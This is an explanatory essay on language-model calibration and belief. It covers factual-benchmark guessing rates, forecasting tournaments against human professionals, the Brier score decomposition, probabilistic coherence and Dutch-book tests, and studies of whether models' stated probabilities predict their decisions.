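This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In November 2026 it ranged from 4% to 59% for leading models. The current table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some models from earlier in the year guessed more, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis later measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

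The guessing rate measures how readily a model abstains, not its calibration error. Suppose two models have identical, perfectly calibrated credences on 100 questions. On 60 questions their credence in their best answer is 0.9, and 54 of those answers are right. On the other 40 it is 0.3, and 12 are right. One model answers everything and gets 34 wrong, so its guessing rate is 100%. The other answers only the first 60, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 6/46, or 13%. The rates differ only because the second model has a higher confidence threshold for answering, and the prompt doesn't specify what probability counts as "confident".

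The second policy does better on the benchmark's net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold of one half. The model that answers everything scores 66 − 34 = 32, and the selective one scores 54 − 6 = 48.

The guessing rate can also be a poor measure of how often a model misleads its users, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers 12% of all questions wrongly. Its guessing rate is therefore about 57%, even though 87% of its answers are right, excluding partially correct ones. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guessing rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. In an earlier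 2026 table, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, but a model can get such a rate just by declining nearly every question.

The hallucination rates that developers report may measure something different from the rate on AA-Omniscience. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which became 2% later that day. This figure came from OpenAI's own evaluation and isn't comparable with the 51% on AA-Omniscience.

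AA-Omniscience shows a large improvement in factual reliability. In 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Fable 5.2 scores 67 on a revised question set, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

### Why forecasting is a cleaner test

Questions about the future avoid several of these problems. The answers can't have been in the model's training data, and the organizers can't deliberately select questions that models will get wrong, since nobody knows the answers yet. Forecasters state probabilities, which can be graded with a proper scoring rule, and resolved questions can serve as training data.

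When models are tested on past events, they may have learned the outcomes in training. Even without knowing the outcomes, a model that knows the recent news can search more effectively. FutureSearch, a company that tests models by having them forecast as if on chosen past dates, could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 benefited from training that ended closer to those dates. Live tournaments remove the risk that a model has learned the answer, but newer models still start with more recent background knowledge.

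The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one such tournament, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best bots. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each p is the probability that team gave. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". A score of zero means a tie.

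In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 over 93 questions. On yes-or-no questions, that average corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a spring 2026 score of −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935) but doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the individual summer ranking, people took the top four places and six of the top ten.

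The successful bots also do more than give a language model a question. The spring winner searched several news sources and combined repeated forecasts, while the best single-prompt bot came 18th of 173. In spring, Metaculus tested eight models with more and less reasoning, and each scored higher with more. Adding bots to a team did not always help, since a summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

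Bots have also reached the top of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the interim standings on 20 August, a bot was first with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Rank among all entrants can overstate a bot's skill, because many people forecast on only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring cup, a simpler Metaculus bot came 33rd against 1,130 people, but also 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

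### ForecastBench and the market price

The third main source of evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed, meaning that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

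Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared their forecasts with that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions to assess, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

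Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related objection that an AI system anchored to markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news doesn't justify a change. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and so has a stake in the comparison. It also cites the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, which had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The objection still matters for calibration, because a system that copied collective forecasts, such as market prices, would be about as well calibrated as the crowd without weighing any evidence itself. A study of about a million resolved questions, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that collective forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

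### What a forecasting score reveals about calibration

A Brier score mixes calibration with two other quantities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973. Group N forecasts by their stated probability q_k, and let n_k be the size of each group, o_k the share of its events that happened and ō the share that happened overall. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

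Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If every question were like that, anyone could get a nearly perfect score. Scores are therefore most comparable when forecasters answer the same questions.

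Suppose two forecasters assess the same 200 events, of which 100 happen. Ana gives 100 of them a probability of 0.7, and 70 of those happen. She gives the rest 0.3, and 30 of those happen. Ben groups the events differently, giving 0.9 to 100 events, of which 75 happen, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 25 happen.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
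| Ben | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Ana and Ben have equal scores, but Ana is perfectly calibrated, while Ben is overconfident by 15 percentage points in both groups. Ben is better, however, at separating events that happen from those that don't. If he said 0.75 and 0.25 instead, his score would improve to 0.1875.

Bots and professionals could tie and still differ in the same way. The earlier gap of 0.02 on ForecastBench could have come entirely from weaker resolution. A good Brier score limits how miscalibrated a forecaster can be, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty and so the reliability term can't exceed the score. But the limit is loose, since a score of 0.10 still allows a typical gap of 32 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

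The calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam is the square root of the reliability term in the decomposition. The model with an error of 51 points therefore has a reliability term of 0.26, and its Brier score must be at least that high. It would have scored better, about 0.25, if it had given its overall accuracy of 46% as its confidence in every answer, so its miscalibration outweighed any information in its percentages. The model with almost the same accuracy and an error of 20 points has a reliability term of only 0.04.

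### The direction of the errors

Models are clearly overconfident on very hard factual questions. Scale's team found systematic overconfidence at launch, and many recent models still have calibration errors about as large as if they always stated high confidence. It is much harder to tell from tournament results whether models are overconfident or underconfident, because a head-to-head score compares two forecasters and doesn't show how often events given a 70% probability happened. A reliability curve, which plots how often events happened against their stated probability, would show this.

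In the spring tournament, the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the average was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were larger. This may be because the bots were slightly more cautious. If the professionals say 0.95 and the bots 0.90, the professionals gain 5 points when the event happens, and the bots gain 69 when it doesn't. The pattern could also arise if the bots had better information on a few questions. Even if the bots were more cautious, they weren't necessarily underconfident, since the professionals might be overconfident.

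Results by question type are no more conclusive. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric ones, but there were only nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range, which removes some of the most overconfident forecasts before scoring. Each question is scored separately, so these results don't show whether a forecaster's probabilities for related events are consistent.

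## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any true answers. They ask a model several logically linked questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't, and measure how far the answers depart from what probability theory requires. Most of the tests use four rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Negation:}\quad & P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1\\
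\text{Additivity:}\quad & P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)\ \text{ if } A \text{ and } B \text{ cannot both be true}\\
\text{Monotonicity:}\quad & P(A)\le P(B)\ \text{ if } A \text{ implies } B\\
\text{Invariance:}\quad & P(A)=P(A')\ \text{ if } A' \text{ is another wording of } A
\end{aligned}$$

The rules of probability apply whatever the facts are, even to questions about next year or questions that nobody can settle. But a model's probabilities can satisfy them without giving any information about which answer is right. For example, if exactly one of three labels applies to each case, a model is coherent if it always assigns a probability of 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to one of any two labels applying.

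### Early tests and the comparison with people

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. Two of these sums were

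$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

When people answer such questions, Z₁ averages about zero but Z₃ is positive. Sums with two more plus terms than minus terms are about twice as far from zero as Z₃. All four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models' sums were closer to zero.

People would produce this pattern if something pulled each of their judgments toward one half. In one psychological model, the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens in them, and combines the count with a prior of strength β centred on one half. If the person's underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

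$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for both and 0.5 for at least one. The judgments are then 0.34, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.50, and Z₁ is zero because the distortions cancel. The probability of B without A is also 0.2, which becomes 0.26, so Z₃ is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The judgments for A and "not A" are 0.34 and 0.66, which still sum to 1, so a model can pass the negation test and still break additivity.

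Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token prediction involves similar implicit inference. A rival account, in which noise corrupts the counting, fits their data equally well.

Other researchers used the rules to look for errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2024) applied them to tasks where nobody can supply the right answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. The paper also introduced ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's forecasts on linked questions to remove this profit. The adjusted forecasts can still be incoherent, because the program corrects the forecast for a statement using its negation, and corrects the forecast for the negation using the negation of that, which may be worded slightly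 differently from the original statement.

A newer model followed some of these rules better than people did. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 Americans answered questions about which candidate would win certain states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the same task, each time with the age, gender, education and region of one of the participants. People sometimes rated a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than either part alone. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination above one of its parts but never above both, and it followed the negation rule almost perfectly. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5 after the election, and a model that had learned who won each state would give coherent answers without any skill at handling uncertainty.

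### Ten questions about each case

The most detailed of these tests is in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026). It compared Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe, to the language model Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. Decision models are a new kind of system that returns a probability instead of text. In 100 of the 160 cases, each model had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it had to decide whether medical abstracts supported a yes, a no or an inconclusive answer to a research question.

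Exactly one of three labels applied to each case. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In the table, s, n and d are the model's probabilities of "yes" to these three questions. A tenth question asked which label applied, and c is the probability the model gave each label in response. The researchers sent every question separately. The table shows the average size of the violations, with the rules written for the first label.

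| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ + n₁ = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| s₁ + d₁ = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| d₁ = s₂ + s₃ | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| d₁ = n₁ | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| s₂ ≤ n₁ and s₂ ≤ d₁ | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| s₁ = c₁ | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The first row covers 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both statements in 196 pairs. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation, a total of 0.53 rather than 1. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, the average violation fell to 0.122, and it answered "yes" twice in 47 pairs and "no" twice in only 10. Qwen's written probabilities had violations above 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev's, but Qwen's violations were larger. About 70% of Qwen's written probabilities were either 0.05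 or 0.95. A pair with one of each sums to 1, but writing 0.95 for both a statement and its negation produces a violation of 0.9.

Li and colleagues ran several controls to check whether something other than better coherence explained Jev's advantage. Confident models are favoured because answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for error. On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the statement itself, the gap was just as large, with violations of 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Double negatives could also have confused Qwen, since "not contradiction" is easy to misread. Without the two labels that cause this problem, Qwen's violation rose to 0.385, while Jev's was 0.057.

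Jev's answers also vary a little when someone repeats a question. The researchers ran every question twice and estimated that a coherent model with this much variation would have a violation of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, but Jev's answers to the two ways of describing "one of the other labels" differed by 0.060 on average, so much of its negation error may come from sensitivity to wording.

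Jev's probabilities satisfy negation better than additivity. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases, and to 1.14 on average. It gave single labels an average of 0.38, where coherence requires 1/3, and gave "either of the other two" 0.62, where coherence requires 2/3. Both errors are about what the Bayesian Sampler's pull toward one half would produce. But the negated statements averaged 0.67, almost exactly the required 2/3, so such a pull can't be the whole explanation. Someone who asks Jev about each option separately should not treat the answers as a distribution.

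### The largest guaranteed profit

Separate rules give separate scores, and a model may pass one and fail another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, combine them by calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee against a model's whole set of probabilities. If p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i the bookmaker's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and M_ij is 1 when event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the profit is

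$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The bookmaker chooses stakes totaling at most 1 to maximize its profit in the worst case. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The parts sum to only 0.7833, so the bookmaker buys a third of a unit of each part, sells a third of a unit of the whole, and makes 0.0111 whatever the return. This profit also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes the parts sum to the whole.

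Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of various stocks and asked them about 14 events concerning the next day's return, in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that making a given model more coherent would improve its forecasts.

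The coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, also depended on the prompt. Its forecasts were more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself. Adding a news headline about the company also increased incoherence, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

### Separate conversations and a single one

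In most of these experiments, the model could not see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues compared asking related questions in separate conversations with asking them in a single one. They wrote 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions, ten each for negation, monotonicity and wording. In separate conversations, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

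When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no representation that persists across conversations.

The high rates are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. The researchers counted a deviation of any size as a failure and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A model with a stable credence of 0.5 would fail most negation tests if the numbers it wrote varied by a few points. A monotonicity scenario has six thresholds, and one reversed pair out of the fifteen counts as a failure. Some of the rewordings also change the question, since a share price can "dip under" $100 during the day without closing below it. Gemini's two answers about Taiwan, which add up to 123%, are harder to explain this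 way.

Newer models can be much more consistent across separate calls. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which in its simplest form is

$$P(A)=P(H)\,P(A\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(A\mid \text{not }H)$$

Here A might be a claim in a news report, and H the hypothesis that its source is careful rather than careless. The prompt included the source's track record, and in separate calls the models estimated P(A), the probability of each kind of source, and the probability of A given each kind. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate of P(A) differed from the total implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by only 1.9.

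The other five models were less consistent, and Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings, so its judgments really did conflict. In every model, larger gaps also came with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because when two ways of getting the same probability give very different answers, at least one must be far from the truth.

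These results do not show that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 carry a set of beliefs from one conversation to the next. Every call about a case contained the same records, so a model could have reached consistent answers by working them out from those records each time. In Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions, the model had to rely on what it remembered about Taiwan or the Donbas, and a different wording might have led it to recall different facts. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of supplied evidence from general progress in models.

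Consistency within one conversation is not evidence of a lasting belief either. Once a model has written 50% for a Democratic victory in 2028, it can subtract to get 50% for the alternative. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democratic victory and 55% to the alternative. If asked about the alternative first in a single conversation, the model could have written 55% and then 45% for a Democratic victory. The two probabilities would add up to 100% in either order, but the probability of a Democratic victory would depend on which question came first.

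### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that separate conversations will always produce this kind of conflict. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (Goldstein, 2024), the reason is that a language model asked for a probability predicts which number is likely to come next in the text. Suppose a model is unsure which of three probability assignments is right for two incompatible events, A and B:

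| Weight the model gives the assignment | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. A model that always writes the most likely number will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, since the first row has the most weight. For "A or B" it will answer 30%, because the other two rows both give that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. If it trades at these prices on bets that pay $100, it will buy the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, sell the bet on "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could instead take the weighted average of the rows and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

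The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's token probabilities are equal for answers that mean the same thing, such as "yes" to a question and "no" to its negation. The second is that the model's probability stays spread over different numbers it could write. Goldstein expects training on text to preserve that spread, because people write many different numbers.

The second assumption is weaker when a model reasons before answering, because it can calculate the average first, and by the end only one number may be a likely continuation. In Potash's tests, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the synthetic problems that stated every probability, even though each question was asked in a separate call. Their answers were usually less coherent when a problem gave its evidence in words or required several linked claims to be true.

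Real models also violate the first assumption. Qwen's token probabilities of 0.11 for "entailment" and 0.42 for "not entailment" don't reflect the labels' meanings, so they are incoherent before the model chooses a word. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts that such failures, where the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to less than 1, lead to Dutch books. If a model samples its answers from Goldstein's table instead of always writing the most likely one, the answers will average 21%, 25% and 46% over many repetitions. Incoherence from this source should therefore largely average out, but the conflicts Potash found in Gemini 3.8 Flash persisted, so at least some of the incoherence in current models must have another cause.

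Goldstein accepts that the argument need not apply to a model that sees its earlier answers. He suggests that each conversation might then have its own agent, with beliefs that disappear when the conversation ends. The results of Filbry and colleagues fit this suggestion, but they don't show that anything in the conversation is an agent.

These tests don't refute the literal claim that language models can never be ideally rational, since a guaranteed loss of 0.002 per unit staked is still a loss. But people don't meet this demanding standard either. Goldstein allows that a model might have beliefs in the ordinary sense if it were coherent as often as people are. On the election questions, GPT-5 was more coherent than the people who had answered them.

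## Do a model's statements and choices come from one underlying degree of belief?

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, order a test, and accept a bet on the result at good odds, all because of that one belief. A language model might produce the same three responses through three separate habits learned in training, in which case its stated probability would be a poor guide to what it will do. Checking stated probabilities against each other can't rule this out, because they are all the same kind of output. We need to compare the model's statements with its choices, and to decide how closely they must agree before we say it has a belief.

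### What would justify the word

On the interpretationist view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's strict 2025 version, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The idea is much older. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to reconstruct a person's values and degrees of belief from a consistent set of preferences. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true.

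Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone is enough for language models. It isn't clear that a model has preferences at all. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations, which they can't easily do with a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four standards for calling it belief-like, each a matter of degree:

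- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on subjects the model should know about, since beliefs are supposed to help explain its success.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the axioms of probability and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

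Accuracy is not enough to identify a representation as belief, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-known facts. One probe was over 80% accurate on simple statements, but Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on a set of common facts that included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

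Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its choice to answer or decline a question. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its token probabilities to measure its confidence, then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. For each 0.1 increase in first-round confidence, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline in the second round. The difficulty of the question had about a tenth as much influence.

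To test whether confidence causes the choice, the researchers altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model responded to new questions. The model declined 66.5% of them under the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift toward high confidence. However, the researchers had chosen the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to decline. Some of the effect would then be unsurprising.

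Models can also fail to use information they have. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a probe could read accurate estimates of hidden information from the models' activations, but the models did not fully turn those estimates, or the ones they wrote out, into good moves.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder leave the activations aside and test whether one degree of belief predicts behaviour. They use 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case has an unknown yes-or-no fact:

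- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical and demographic profile;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation;
- whether the average result of a social science experiment was higher in condition A than in condition B.

The model answers 16 prompts about each case. Three ask how likely the fact is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no further instruction. The other 12 combine four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33%) with three ways of expressing them: as a probability, in terms of how serious mistakes would be, or as a bet.

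Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability of saying yes to decision j depends on z through

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Because β is positive, a higher z makes a yes more likely. The ratio of α to β sets the threshold, and β determines how sharply the model's choices change around it. With α = 4.2 and β = 3, for example, the model recommends screening 8% of the time when z is 0.10, half the time when it is 0.20, and 84% of the time when it is 0.30. The probabilities the model writes out vary around z itself, so they fix the scale of z.

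The researchers estimate α and β for every prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they infer z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, or from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. Their main measure is concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5.

The most capable of the nine models reached concordances of 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions. In a harder test, the researchers used the same α and β for all framings and put the instructed threshold into the formula. They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted choices in the third. They then did the same for a new domain, and for a new framing and a new domain together. Predictions stayed accurate for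 the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

A clinic's risk calculator that turned each profile into a score and compared it with a list of thresholds would also show high concordance, so high concordance doesn't require a sophisticated mind. Some agreement between answers is also expected because the cases differ. An elderly patient with diabetes is an obvious candidate for screening and a healthy young one isn't, so even separate habits would often produce matching answers if each was a sensible response to the profile. But if those habits had relied on different parts of the profile, a second hidden number should have helped explain the answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

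In these results, the probability that the best models wrote when asked directly had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. This is compatible with the poor calibration of verbalized percentages, because a model can accurately report a badly calibrated belief. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model is well calibrated from whether it acts consistently with its stated probabilities, since either can be true without the other.

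### Bets and diagnoses that don't match

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement. They measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, then put them in situations where their confidence should guide what they do.

In the first, the models bet on forecasting questions from Metaculus at stated market odds. A practice round with a fair coin showed that most of the models understood the task. On the forecasting questions, no model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. But when the researchers changed the payoff the models were supposed to maximize, the direction of the bets stayed the same about 90% of the time. Something stable other than the stated confidence seems to have guided the bets.

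The models may have backed the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model's credence is 0.60 and the market price is 0.75, the better bet is on "no", because "yes" costs too much. A model that bets on "yes" because it thinks "yes" is likely counts as inconsistent, even though its belief guided its choice. The coin wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

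In the second situation, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they were told was reliable. In the third, a user told them that their answer was wrong. A consistent model would search more often, and defer to the user more often, when its confidence was low. Most models showed this tendency, but only moderately, and in the search test some combinations of model and confidence measure did not show it. Calibration barely predicted consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17, though this is a rough estimate because there were only seven models.

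Yamin and colleagues designed a test that requires no assumptions about a model's goals. They asked GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, each model chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, the decision shouldn't add any.

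Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, of whom 18 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The condition is present in 45% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the model's decisions contain information about who is ill that its stated probabilities leave out.

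All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, though by quite different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. A second test checked whether the decisions shifted steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly shifted in the wrong direction in one.

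Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. The proof assumes that the agent's values depend only on its action and the patient's true condition. If they could also depend on the patient's profile, any behaviour would look rational under some set of values. A model could still pass while misreporting its beliefs, if it did so carefully enough.

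### The same order on different scales

Many of these conflicts are compatible with a single underlying degree of belief. For example, a model might apply a 20% threshold correctly when told to, but be so reluctant to gamble that it accepts a bet at 4:1 odds only if its credence is above 35%, even though the bet breaks even at 20%. Its choices would then conflict whenever its credence was between 20% and 35%.

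| Patient | Credence | Told to screen at 20% or above | Offered a 4:1 bet that the patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | Doesn't screen | Declines |
| B | 0.25 | Screens | Declines |
| C | 0.45 | Screens | Accepts |

The model's answers about patient B contradict each other. But the patients are in the same order in both columns, and an observer who knows the two thresholds can predict every choice. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, whose thresholds differed between framings and were often higher for bets. The thresholds of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, were close to the instructed ones.

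Imprecise reporting could also explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. Suppose a model has credences of 0.3 and 0.4 that two patients are ill, but writes 35% for both. If it decides to treat only the second, that decision shows a difference that the written numbers leave out, even though one credence per patient governs both the report and the decision. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test using the number they had inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true state beyond that number.

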